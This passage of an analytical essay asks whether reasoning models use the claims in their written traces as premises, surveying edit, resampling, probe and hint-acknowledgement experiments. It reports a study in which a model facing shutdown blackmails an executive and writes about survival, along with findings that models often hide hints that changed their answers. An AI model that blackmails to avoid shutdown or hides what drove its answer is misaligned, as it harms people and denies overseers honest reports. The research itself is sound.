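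Bogdan and colleagues also measure the effect of one sentence on a later one, with a formula much like the premise effect. They take the probability that the later sentence appears when the earlier one is present, and subtract the probability that it appears when the earlier one is replaced by something with a different meaning. They judge whether two sentences mean the same thing by comparing vectors for whole sentences. This comparison works for plans and doubts, but it would probably treat "24 × 17 = 408" and "24 × 17 = 398" as having the same meaning.

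Resampling is most useful for claims that have no obvious opposite to substitute. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which a model managing a company's email reads that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In some runs the model blackmails him, and the traces contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader would naturally take this as the premise for the blackmail.

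Macar and colleagues resampled each trace until the idea of survival no longer came up, which took only about one to four attempts. Removing the idea had almost no effect on what the model finally did, and less effect than removing the sentences that planned the blackmail. They warn that they looked only at outputs, so this is not conclusive evidence about whether self-preservation plays a part. Still, readers have good grounds not to treat the sentence about survival as the model's reason for acting.

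### Edits the model would hardly ever write

A competent model would almost never write "24 × 17 = 398", so the edit test examines how it behaves in an unusual situation. Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters in the blackmail traces by adding sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other traces had little effect on the rate of blackmail, while sentences the model produced at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The model ignored about a quarter of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11% of its own.

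This pattern reversed in mathematics problems, where the model ignored 9% of the handwritten sentences and 32% of its own. Arithmetic edits may therefore be less prone to this problem than edits to a decision. However, the inserted sentences were remarks such as "But I'm not sure", and none of them changed a result.

The next-token probabilities are the same whether an experimenter enters 398 or the model samples it, because the context contains the same tokens. A model can distinguish an inserted line only from the text, including how unlikely the line is given what came before. The best edits are therefore ones that the model might well have produced. With a product like 4,387 × 6,129, an experimenter could resample the line until the model makes an error, then continue from there.

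Models tend to retract or override an unlikely edit, which lowers the premise effect. A high effect is therefore good evidence that later steps use the claim, even if the edit was clumsy, but a low effect may only reflect the clumsy edit. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* avoids editing for most of its analysis, on the grounds that the results depend on how a model interprets the altered text. Instead, it cuts the trace short and asks the model for an answer. This shows when the answer changes, and so whether it had settled before the claim appeared, but not whether the model reasoned from the claim's content.

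Another way to avoid unlikely text is to leave the line in place and stop later tokens from attending to it. Bogdan and colleagues also tried this, and the results agreed only modestly with those from resampling, with an average correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Blocking attention may also put the model in a state it never normally enters.

### Claims the model can recover from elsewhere

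The 15 silent overrides in the ticket example have an innocent explanation, since the 24 and the 17 are still in the question. Yee and colleagues examined this with GPT-4 by putting errors in three places. In the ticket trace, they would look like this:

- a copying error, where the first line begins "23 × 17", although the question says 24;
- a calculation error, where the first line reads "24 × 17 = 398";
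- a propagated error, where the first line reads "24 × 17 = 398" and the next one begins "398 − 8".

GPT-4 recovered most often from copying errors, where it could look up the right number, and least often from propagated errors, where the wrong number appeared twice. Open retractions followed the same order, but silent overrides depended much less on where the error was. The premise effect of a single claim can therefore vary with how much of the surrounding text contradicts it, even if the model's general tendency to rely on what it writes stays the same.

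Von Recum and colleagues' results also suggest that models recover by redoing the reasoning. They changed traces 30% of the way through and let a different model continue them. The smallest model recovered in 65% of cases when continuing its own traces. When a strong 32-billion-parameter model continued the smallest model's traces, the rate rose to 97%. When the smallest model continued the strong model's traces, it recovered in only 67% of cases. Recovery depended mostly on the ability of the model that continued, and very little on the quality of the text it inherited.

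The cleanest test uses a claim that the model can't get from anywhere else. Suppose the treasurer wants a safety margin but doesn't say how large, and the trace reads "I'll add a margin of 10 euros", which brings the budget to 410. Changing the 10 to 20 contradicts nothing in the question. Suppose also that 97 of 100 edited runs then give 420, compared with 2 of 100 unedited runs. The premise effect is 0.95. A silent return to 410 would be much stronger evidence against use than the overrides of 398 were, because nothing in the edited text would lead the model back to 10. However, the margin is a working assumption, and a model that sticks to its own choices may still recalculate its sums.

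## Checking whether the answer was settled before the claim was written

The edit test shows what a model does when a claim changes, but not whether the model needed the claim to reach its answer. A model that can multiply 24 by 17 without writing anything down may already be set to answer 400 when it writes "24 × 17 = 408". In that case the line did not lead the model to the answer, even though the subtraction follows from it.

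To check whether the answer settled before the claim was written, an experimenter has to locate the point at which the answer settled. Many machine-learning papers call this settling "commitment", but it differs from a premising policy, which is about a claim rather than the answer.

### Stopping the trace and asking for an answer

Forced answering is one way to find the settling point. Experimenters cut the trace after a sentence, add words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the probability the model gives each answer. They repeat this at many points. Here are invented figures for a longer version of the ticket trace.

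| Trace cut after | Probability of 400 |
|---|---|
| The question, with no trace | 0.35 |
| "The group needs 24 tickets at 17 euros." | 0.40 |
| "24 × 17 = 408." | 0.97 |
| "408 − 8 = 400." | 0.99 |
| "Check: 20 × 17 is 340 and 4 × 17 is 68, so 408 is right." | 0.99 |

Suppose no other answer ever has a probability above 0.2. Then 400 is the most likely answer throughout. If an answer settles when it becomes the most likely and stays so, 400 settled before the trace began. If we look for the largest jump in confidence instead, it settled with "24 × 17 = 408". Researchers have used both rules. Under the first, the product would seem to have come too late to matter, although writing it raised the probability of 400 from 0.40 to 0.97.

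Forcing an answer also requires new computation. If the model gives the right answer when forced to after one sentence, it can reach that answer without the rest of the trace, but it may not have done so before it was asked. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* acknowledges that the words added to force an answer push the model towards one when it might have gone on deliberating.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define settling more strictly for yes-or-no questions. At each token before the answer appears, they compute

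δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where each probability covers the set of phrases that would express that answer. When δ is 2, "yes" is about 7.4 times as likely as "no", which gives it 88% of their combined probability. The answer settles at the first point where it leads by at least 2 and never falls behind again.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, answered questions such as whether four numbers add up to an even number, using a fixed format that ended with a verdict. In the three versions of this task, the answer settled an average of 17 to 20 tokens before the verdict, and in a task comparing two sums it settled 31 tokens before. The model got only 84% of the comparisons right, but the leading answer just before the verdict always matched the one it gave, so the measure tracks the model's answer whether or not that answer is correct.

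Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that the text after settling is irrelevant or unfaithful. If the answer settled 17 tokens before the verdict, a written sum could still have produced it, because the model may have written the sum before those 17 tokens. To judge a particular claim, we need to know whether the answer settled before that claim, not just before the verdict.

### Reading the answer from activations

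The other method trains a probe to predict the model's final answer from its activations. Once trained, it can estimate the answer at any point without interrupting the trace. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a probe using one token's activations at a time performed near chance on long traces. An attention probe, which combines the activations of many tokens and learns how much weight to give each, performed much better.

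A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the answer. The model may not be using that information, and the probe may have found something other than a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) illustrates the second problem with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the way through the trace, the probe identified the final answer 29.4% of the time, hardly better than the 26.7% it would get by always guessing the most common letter. By the end of the trace, its accuracy was 91.5%.

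The study then tested the probe at the token just before the model first mentioned an option that it would not finally choose. The probe picked out the option about to be mentioned 79.4% of the time and the final answer only 30.3% of the time, so it seems to have detected what the model was about to write. The study presents this as auxiliary evidence, not as a contradiction of Boppana and colleagues, who used larger models and gave their probes the whole trace so far instead of a 64-token window.

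### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly tests factual recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps. Alongside the probe and forced answering, they used a monitor, a second language model that read the trace so far and output the answer the trace had reached, if any.

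On the easier test, the probe and forced answering predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start, well before the monitor could find an answer in the text. On the harder one, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measure the mismatch by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace. A result near 0 means they rise at similar rates. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier test and 0.012 on the harder one. GPT-OSS scored 0.435 and 0.227, so a considerable mismatch remained even on hard questions.

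One of the easy questions asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe was more than 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's answer before the reasoning began, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Another question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first predicted the Python 2 answer, and its confidence rose to 90%. At the 38th step the model noticed the difference between the two versions, and both its written answer and the probe's prediction changed. "This is Python 3" looks like a premise that affected the answer in the second trace, while nothing the model wrote in the first trace had a comparable effect.

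Whether a question is easy also depends on the model. Among versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the probe could generally identify the answer earlier in larger models. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, probably because the model knew fewer of the answers in advance.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* found that answers also settled early on harder problems. It used forced answering after every sentence with three models of 14 to 26 billion parameters, on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. It left out questions that a model answered correctly with no trace, which would have excluded the ticket question in the table above. In the mathematics traces of one model, gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence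 usually produced most of the increase. That model's answers settled after 43% to 68% of the trace, depending on the test, while the Gemma model's often settled after only 13% to 23%.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* concludes that model family matters more than task difficulty, while Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* left out questions that needed no reasoning, and these included many of the cases in which Boppana and colleagues found that the answer settled earliest. Averages can also hide sudden changes. If four traces settle abruptly at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length, their average accuracy rises gradually, as it did on the harder test.

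Many of gpt-oss-20b's mathematics traces also went through other answers before the final one, with an average confidence of 0.69. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. The text before the settling point therefore did more than delay an answer the model already had.

### Decisions about what to do

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied how gpt-oss-20b chose moves in a small game. The model had to move around a nine-by-nine text grid, collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it received the whole grid, wrote its reasoning and chose to go left, right, up or down. For each of 1,276 decisions, the researchers stopped the reasoning at up to 80 points and recorded the probability of each move.

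The preferred move settled about halfway through the trace, with a median of 50.6% of the text remaining. It settled after 32% of the text in the shortest quarter of traces and after 60% in the longest quarter. It changed six times on average before settling. In 753 decisions, there was also an identifiable sentence in which the model stated its choice. The preference settled before that sentence in all but one of these decisions, by a median of 523 tokens.

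Descriptions of the grid fell from 68% of sentences before the settling point to 29% after it, while sentences that worked out what to do rose from 25% to 45%. Much of the text that a reader would take as the reasoning behind a move therefore came after forced answering could already predict the move. The same model labeled these sentences, and a human check found that 78% of its "working out" labels were correct.

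The gap in the paper's title is between what the model seems to believe about the grid and what it does. Okcu and colleagues used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. Then

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move it chose

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.8 to being in a cell where going up is worth 1, and 0.2 to being in one where going up is worth 0. Going left is worth 0.5 in both. Going up has an expected value of 0.8, so if the model goes left, the gap is 0.3.

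Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the probes located the model less accurately afterwards, so a more accurate representation of its position doesn't explain the reduction. The model's preferred move could also change while its view of the grid stayed the same. Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions about the current grid at different points in the reasoning. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In three other cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and still moved that way. An auditor who reads "there is a wall to the left" therefore can't assume that the model used this fact to choose its move. However, the questions were separate from the original reasoning and may have brought up facts the model had not used.

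Some decisions seem to settle before the model writes anything. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning, and the probe predicted well whether the model would refuse a request or comply. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict, before a model had produced any reasoning tokens, whether it would call an external tool. When they altered the activations to push the model towards the opposite decision, it switched in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The model then often justified the new decision in its trace instead of resisting it.

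This doesn't happen in every task. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that had to decide whether to intervene or stay silent. When the model reasoned first, a probe predicted the decision hardly better than the text alone allowed until the reasoning was nearly over. After the reasoning, the probe scored 0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model decided without reasoning, the probe scored 0.997 as soon as the model had read the prompt. The same kind of decision can settle early or late, depending on whether the model reasons about it.

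### When an unwritten premise does the work

Suppose the user adds, "The treasurer thinks we owe 408." The model might write, "The voucher is probably for a later purchase, so the group owes 408." Without the treasurer's remark, it would have subtracted the voucher and answered 400. The trace includes a reason for the new answer but no mention of the remark that prompted it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews the experiments that test for this. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

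Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. In the 10,276 cases where one of the five written hints was influential, a language model classified 69.7% of the traces as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Young ran each condition only once per question, so some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint.

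Acknowledgement rates also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a supposedly leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but they acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 74.8%, compared with 39% in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement.

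A second scoring method, which first searched for telltale phrases, gives quite different results for some hints. It counted the opinion of a Stanford professor as acknowledged in 97.3% of cases, compared with only 53.9% for the judge. The judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, not just whether the trace mentioned it. That criterion suits our purposes better because a model can mention the professor without using the professor's opinion as a premise. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers, so readers who see only the final answer are less likely to learn about the hint.

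A hint that the trace never mentions can still affect the answer through the written reasoning. In the example, the treasurer's remark may have made the model doubt the voucher, and the written doubt may then have produced 408. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues on such grounds that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the reasoning, and suggests that the relative size of the two depends on the hint. A hint that openly gives the answer encourages the model to justify that answer afterwards, whereas a subtle hint may have more of its effect through the reasoning.

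Macar and colleagues describe two ways an unmentioned hint might affect a trace. It might lead the model to write a plainly bad argument that it would otherwise reject, or it might slightly bias many sentences, none of which looks wrong. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) uses a method that can help show where such an influence enters. It takes traces that reached a planted answer without mentioning the cue, cuts them every four sentences, and attaches each piece to the same question with the cue removed. The model then answers 30 times from each piece. If the planted answer becomes more likely, the influence must have come from the text of the trace.

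To use this method on the ticket question, we would remove the treasurer's remark but keep the sentence about the voucher. If the model still answers 408, the sentence is enough to produce that answer. If it goes back to 400, the sentence was not enough without the remark. Either way, the written reasons are incomplete, because they leave out why the model came to doubt the voucher. But if the answer stays at 408, the model does reason from what it wrote, and the claim can be a premise despite its odd origin. Frankish takes the same view of the insecure man, whose self-assurance fails to be a belief for some reason other than his therapeutic motive.

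### Does early settling rule out a premising policy?

If a model was already going to answer 400, it didn't need the line about 408 to find that answer. It could still have a policy of using 408 as a premise, because such a policy can make a difference without changing this particular answer.

The line that checks the product in the longer ticket trace left the probability of 400 at 0.99, as a successful check normally would. We need to see what happens when the check fails to know whether it was real. An experimenter could change the line to "20 × 17 is 340 and 4 × 17 is 78, so it should be 418". If the model still answers 400 without comment, the check had no influence on the answer.

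*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* did something similar with gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, by adding or subtracting up to 5 from a share of the numbers in a trace. When it altered 20% of the numbers after the settling point, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When it altered 20% of the numbers before that point and cut off the rest of the trace, the answer stayed the same in 61%. This is good evidence that the earlier text matters more. But when it altered half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the later text sometimes affected the answer too. Some of the altered numbers may have been statements of the answer itself, which the model could have copied.

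Okcu and colleagues found that adding one sentence, which said that the model's second-favourite move was correct, could overturn even a strong preference. The model switched to that move every time when the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. So a settled answer is one that didn't change again in that run, but different text might have changed it. Because the added sentence named a move, the test is clearer evidence that models respond to written conclusions than that they reason from written premises.

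The model may also have two sufficient routes to the answer. Suppose the organiser remembers paying 400 euros for the same outing last year. She works out the bill anyway, writes 408 and subtracts 8. She used 408 as a premise, though she would have given the same total without the calculation. A model that can multiply internally may be in a similar position. Unlike forced answering, the edit test can show whether it also relied on the written figure.

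People also justify conclusions they have already reached. Ally, for example, will ask for an acquittal whatever she finds in the file. The premise that her client is innocent still guides how she prepares the case, but she doesn't use it to decide what verdict to ask for.

Rationalisation is a less honest version of this. Suppose someone buys a car because she likes the colour, then tells her friends, and herself, that she chose it because it is cheap to run. That explanation is false, but she may still adopt the claim about running costs as a premise from then on. What she does with the claim matters much more than when she adopted it. If she treats it as a premise, she will use it to plan next year's budget and will have to reconsider that budget if the first fuel bills are high. If she mentions running costs only when someone questions the purchase, and ignores them in her budget, she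 has no policy of using the claim as a premise.

The same applies to the tool calls that Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed. The model's written reasons can't explain why it switched, because the experimenters caused the switch by altering its activations. But the model may still have adopted those reasons as premises, which we could test by asking about something else they bear on. For instance, if it justified a web search by writing that its information was out of date, it should also be cautious when the next question depends on recent events. If it confidently answers that question from memory, the reason was probably only a justification for the search.

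### Judging a particular line

A reader with access to the model can combine forced answering with the edit test. The table again uses the edit of 408 to 398, which would make the total 390.

| When the answer settled | Answer after the edit | What the results count against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the claim | 400, without comment | That this answer depended on the line |
| Before the claim | 390 | That the model needed the line to find 400, and also that the line was mere decoration |
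| With the claim or later | 390 | That the line was mere decoration |
| With the claim or later | 400, without comment | That the model relied on the written figure, although writing the line may have helped it to calculate |

Runs in which the model openly retracts 398 don't belong in any of these rows.

In the grid game, the median decision settled about halfway through the trace, so early settling gives no reason to dismiss the claims in the first half of a typical trace. For later claims, it rules out only that they first led the model to its choice. On an easy recall question, where the answer may be fixed before the first word, this can apply to the whole trace. Even then, it applies only to the answer that the experimenters measured. A model that had settled on a bill of 400 from the start could still have worked out the price of the tickets, 408, as it wrote, and it might use that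 figure when the user asks what the group would owe without the voucher.

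## Testing whether the commitment lasts and can be withdrawn

If the first line of the ticket trace reads "24 × 17 = 398" and the model then answers 390, it has used the edited figure once, in the next line. A policy also covers occasions that have not arisen, so to test whether the model has a policy, we have to ask it another question to which the claim is relevant.

### The new-question test

One test is to ask the model, after it has answered, what two such groups would pay without vouchers. If 398 is still a premise, the answer will be 2 × 398 = 796. If it isn't, the model will probably work from the true product and answer 816. Neither number appears in the trace, so the model can't copy it. The question leaves out the vouchers so that the model can't get either number by doubling its last answer, which would give 780.

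In the invented results for the edit test, the model answered 390 in 60 of 100 runs, openly retracted 398 in 25, and answered 400 without comment in 15. Suppose we ask the new question in all 100 runs.

| Answer to the first question | Runs | Then answers 796 | Then answers 816 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Says that 398 is wrong and answers 400 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| 400 without comment | 15 | 4 | 11 |

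Of the 60 runs that relied on 398 at first, 51 (85%) did so again. Someone would have to read the other nine to see how the model stopped using 398. If it writes "that product should be 408" before answering 816, it has openly withdrawn its premise, which a policy allows. If it gives 816 without comment, its use of 398 has lapsed.

The 25 retractions test whether withdrawing a claim ends its use. It didn't in one case, where the model called 398 wrong and then calculated with it. The four runs that ignored 398 at first and relied on it later don't fit a policy of using either figure.

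The test requires editing the trace, because with the original trace the answer would be 816 whether or not the model relied on the written 408.

An experimenter can test how long a premise lasts within a single trace by having the model work out train times and a seating plan before it reaches the question about two groups. Suppose the share of answers that are 796 falls from 85% to 40% when several thousand tokens of other work come first. The model may have lost track of the figure, or it may have had more opportunities to notice the mistake, so the experimenter again needs to count open corrections separately.

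### What is left of a trace in the next turn

When the new question comes in a later message, the model may no longer have its earlier trace as input. This depends on the developer, and practice has changed. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* said that the company's programming interface automatically removed earlier reasoning, so its Claude models did not see it in later turns. Anthropic's newer guide, *Thinking*, describes how reasoning can now carry over. Each response includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The application sends this copy back with the next message, and Anthropic's server decrypts it to rebuild the model's input. Users see at most a summary written by a different model.

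For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also checks whether anything earlier in the conversation has changed since the model produced the reasoning. If it has, the server rejects the request or, if the application sets that option, drops the affected reasoning and all the reasoning after it. The check is on by default only for accounts created since 31 August 2026. Earlier reasoning is also lost when the conversation moves to a model that can't read it. If an application replaces a long conversation with a short summary, no earlier reasoning remains and the model "thinks afresh".

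Suppose the treasurer asks whether 420 euros will cover the bill with a sensible margin. In its trace, the model settles on a margin of 10 euros, which brings the total to 410, and it replies only "Yes, 420 is enough." The treasurer then asks what margin it used. If the trace is still available, the model can answer 10. Otherwise, nothing in the conversation favours 10 over 15 or 20, so the model has to make up a figure and can't keep to any margin it adopted in the first turn.

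The ticket price is a less clear case. Even without the trace, the model can add the voucher back to the amount in its visible reply, "You owe 390 euros", and get 398, so an answer of 796 in the next turn doesn't show that the trace was still there. A premise that the reply states or makes easy to work out can outlast one that appears only in the reasoning.

These arrangements also limit who can run the tests, because outsiders can't change 408 to 398 in an encrypted trace. But an application is allowed to remove old reasoning altogether, so an experimenter can ask about the margin repeatedly, in some runs with the reasoning in place and in others without it. If the model answers 10 in nearly every run with the reasoning but gives various figures without it, the earlier trace made its answers consistent.

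Summaries and memory files, in which a model writes notes for later conversations, can keep a claim available for much longer. In one example instruction for writing a summary, Anthropic asks the model to preserve every "stated assumption". A note that reads "Tickets: 418 euros" doesn't show whether 418 is the price or a budget figure with a margin, so a model reading it in a later conversation may mistake a working assumption for a fact. "Budget on 418 for this outing, though the tickets cost 408" preserves the purpose as well as the number, so it comes closer to recording a policy.

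A bare note also makes it harder to withdraw a claim when there is good reason to. If the note gives only the total, a model that reads it months later can't redo the multiplication or work out how a change in the ticket price would affect the result. People rely on notebooks too, so a model that relies on a file can still have a policy. But part of what maintains that policy is outside the model, where someone else can alter it.

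### Other purposes and higher stakes

Changing the purpose of a question helps separate Bratman's acceptance in a context from superbelief. Suppose tickets for one group cost 408, and a trace says, "The treasurer wants a margin, so I'll budget 418." We can then ask the model how much to set aside for two such groups and how much the ticket office will charge them. If the model has accepted 418 only for budgeting, it should answer 836 and 816. If it answers 836 to both, it is treating the budget figure as the price.

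Superbelief requires the model to rely on the claim even when it should rely only on truths. A good way to test this is with a claim the question leaves open. Suppose the voucher's terms are ambiguous and the model concludes that the voucher covers the whole group. We then ask for a rough figure to text to friends, and for the figure to put in a contract with the venue. A model that subtracts the voucher in the text message but asks to see the terms before drafting the contract has accepted the claim without superbelieving it. The edited 398 is less suitable because a model that checks its work before putting a figure in a contract will discover the mistake, which would show that it checks but not how it treats claims that survive checking.

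Using the claim in both places is weaker evidence than it seems, because a careless model would do that with any claim. The experimenter should therefore include a claim for which the model has little basis, such as a guess about whether children travel free. If the model puts that guess into the contract as readily as the claim about the voucher, it isn't distinguishing claims it may rely on when the truth matters from claims it may not.

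Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers are consistent with each other when the purpose and stakes change. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for chronic kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they gave the model 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, such as the patient having the disease, and thirteen asked for a decision. The decision prompts described the stakes by setting a probability threshold, stating how bad the two possible mistakes were relative to each other, or offering a bet.

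Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers. For each yes-or-no decision j, they fitted

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)) and βⱼ is positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. They estimated z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. With the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They remained accurate for types of decision and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the equation. Adding a second hidden number didn't improve them. Weaker models were much less predictable and more sensitive to framing. For instance, they often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in another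 way.

For the best models, one inferred degree of belief therefore predicts answers to new prompts. But it is closer to Frankish's basic belief than to a premise. If missing a case of kidney disease is r times as bad as an unnecessary test, a patient should be screened when the probability of disease is at least 1/(r + 1), which is 33% when r is 2 and 5% when r is 19. A model that gives the disease a 12% probability should therefore decline to screen when r is 2 and agree when r is 19. A model that had taken "this patient is healthy" as a premise would decline both times, because its reasoning would leave out the possibility of disease. The strongest of the three models that Smolin and Wilder examined for this changed its decisions with the stakes roughly as the prompts required, which suggests that it was acting on a credence.

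The prompts encouraged this by mentioning probabilities, costs and bets, so the result doesn't show that models never reason from premises. The 16 prompts were also independent of one another, so consistent answers show that separate runs agree about a patient, not that any one run kept to something it had written.

### How a degree of belief moves during reasoning

A second experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a written trace. Smolin and Wilder took 30 cases from each area and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. The first prompt did not ask for a number, so the later answers were less likely to just copy one.

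Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning resembled each other more than answers that followed different pieces about the same case. The measure is

intraclass correlation = variation between pieces of reasoning / total variation

and it was typically around 0.5. So about half of the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a given case depended on which reasoning it had happened to write. One trace might lead the model to put a patient's risk near 0.2 and another to put it near 0.4, although the patient's details were the same.

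Smolin and Wilder also had the models answer all 16 prompts after each reasoning trace. Some of the answers predicted the rest better when both followed the same trace than when they followed different traces, sometimes by a wide margin. A trace therefore also affects answers to questions it wasn't written for, as the condition about new occasions requires. However, a page of reasoning can shift later answers through its tone or emphasis, without the model using any particular claim as a premise. To show that the model uses a claim as a premise, an experimenter would have to change that one claim in the trace and see whether all 16 answers moved in the direction the change implies.

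### Who would hold the policy

Suppose one conversation contains the line "24 × 17 = 398" while another contains "24 × 17 = 408". The same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, produce the next token in both. If the policies were in the weights, the weights would contain two conflicting policies at once. It makes more sense to say that the weights store what the model has learned about multiplication, and that a policy about this particular bill belongs to something more local.

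The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are dealing with a virtual entity bound to a conversation's memory thread, not with the abstract model or the hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out the candidates that Chalmers considers:

- the model, which Chalmers sets aside because numbers compute nothing until hardware runs them;
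- a hardware instance, meaning the machines that run the model, which he sets aside because providers can move a conversation from one machine to another without the user noticing;
- a virtual instance, meaning one running copy of the model spread over several machines, which he sets aside because a provider can switch models in mid-conversation without seeming to end whatever the user was talking to;
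- a thread, which is a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before it.

Of these, the thread is the best candidate for holding a premising policy about the tickets, because it lasts as long as the conversation and passes the claim on. But the thread can outlast the policy. If a provider switches to a model that can't read the earlier reasoning, the next step still receives the visible conversation, so it belongs to the same thread on Chalmers's account, but a premise that appeared only in the reasoning is lost. In a system with memory files, the claim can outlast the thread and pass into a new one.

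Congdon doubts that threads are as unified as this suggests. An engineer could alternate between two models at every token, and Congdon expects the text would still be coherent. A single instruction, such as one to play a villain, can also reverse what a model seems to believe. On Congdon's view, if threads exist at all, they exist token by token, with each token produced by a set of weights and the text before it.

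Token-by-token threads would be too short to hold a policy, but in Congdon's example both models could keep using 408 because both would be reading the same line. Their weights would still matter, since a stronger model is more likely to notice a mistake in inherited text, as von Recum and colleagues found when they had models continue one another's traces. Smolin and Wilder call this combination of weights and text an "instance". In their experiment, answers given after different pieces of reasoning still partly predicted one another, so what guides the answers is partly common to all instances of a model and partly specific to one. It is reasonable to ascribe a policy about the ticket bill to the model together with the text it is working from, for as long as that text contains the claim.

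Chalmers offers a way to describe this without deciding whether the system has a mind. A system has a "quasi-belief" that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. A model that keeps answering 796 would plausibly qualify. But Chalmers concedes that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has them. Having one doesn't imply that a system has committed itself to anything.

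### Withdrawing a claim for a reason

A premising policy has to be open to withdrawal, so a model that could never give up 408 would not have one, even though it would pass the new-question test. We therefore need to see what makes the model stop using the claim and what it does afterwards. The table lists four patterns, all starting from a trace that contains "24 × 17 = 408".

| What the user says | What the model does | Pattern | Does it fit a policy? |
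|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets actually cost 18 euros | Gives 424 for the bill and 864 for two groups without vouchers | Withdrawal for a reason | Yes |
| Nothing about the price | Starts calculating with 418, without comment | Drift | Only as a lapse that the model corrects once it notices |
| "I'm sure it's 418. Please trust me." | Agrees and calculates with 418 | Yielding | Poorly |
| Tickets actually cost 18 euros | Goes on calculating with 408 | Lock-in | No |

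To withdraw a claim, the model must also revise everything that depended on it. If the model accepts the new price of 18 euros but still says that the group owes 400, it is still relying on the old price for the total.

Reasoning models do correct themselves. The results from von Recum and colleagues and from *ARBOR* suggest that models often respond to a problem in the text and that an open rejection tends to last. Anthropic likewise says that Claude checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. But Anthropic is describing its own product, and users see only a summary of the reasoning, so they can't check the wording of a retraction against the reasoning itself.

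There is also a theory on which withdrawal should become harder as a trace grows. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call it hypothesis lock-in. A model's first few tokens select a hypothesis h₀. It then draws each later step Rₜ from

P(Rₜ | question, h₀, R₁, …, Rₜ₋₁)

so that steps that support h₀ are more likely than steps that contradict it. As supporting text accumulates, the model's confidence rises, but whether it is right still depends on h₀. A model that began with a wrong hypothesis would become more and more confident in it.

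Hiremath and Hiremath assume lock-in in their mathematical model, so the derivation doesn't show that language models behave this way. Lock-in also doesn't follow merely from each token depending on the earlier ones, because a model that has learned to check its sums may be more likely to write "wait" after a wrong line than after a correct one.

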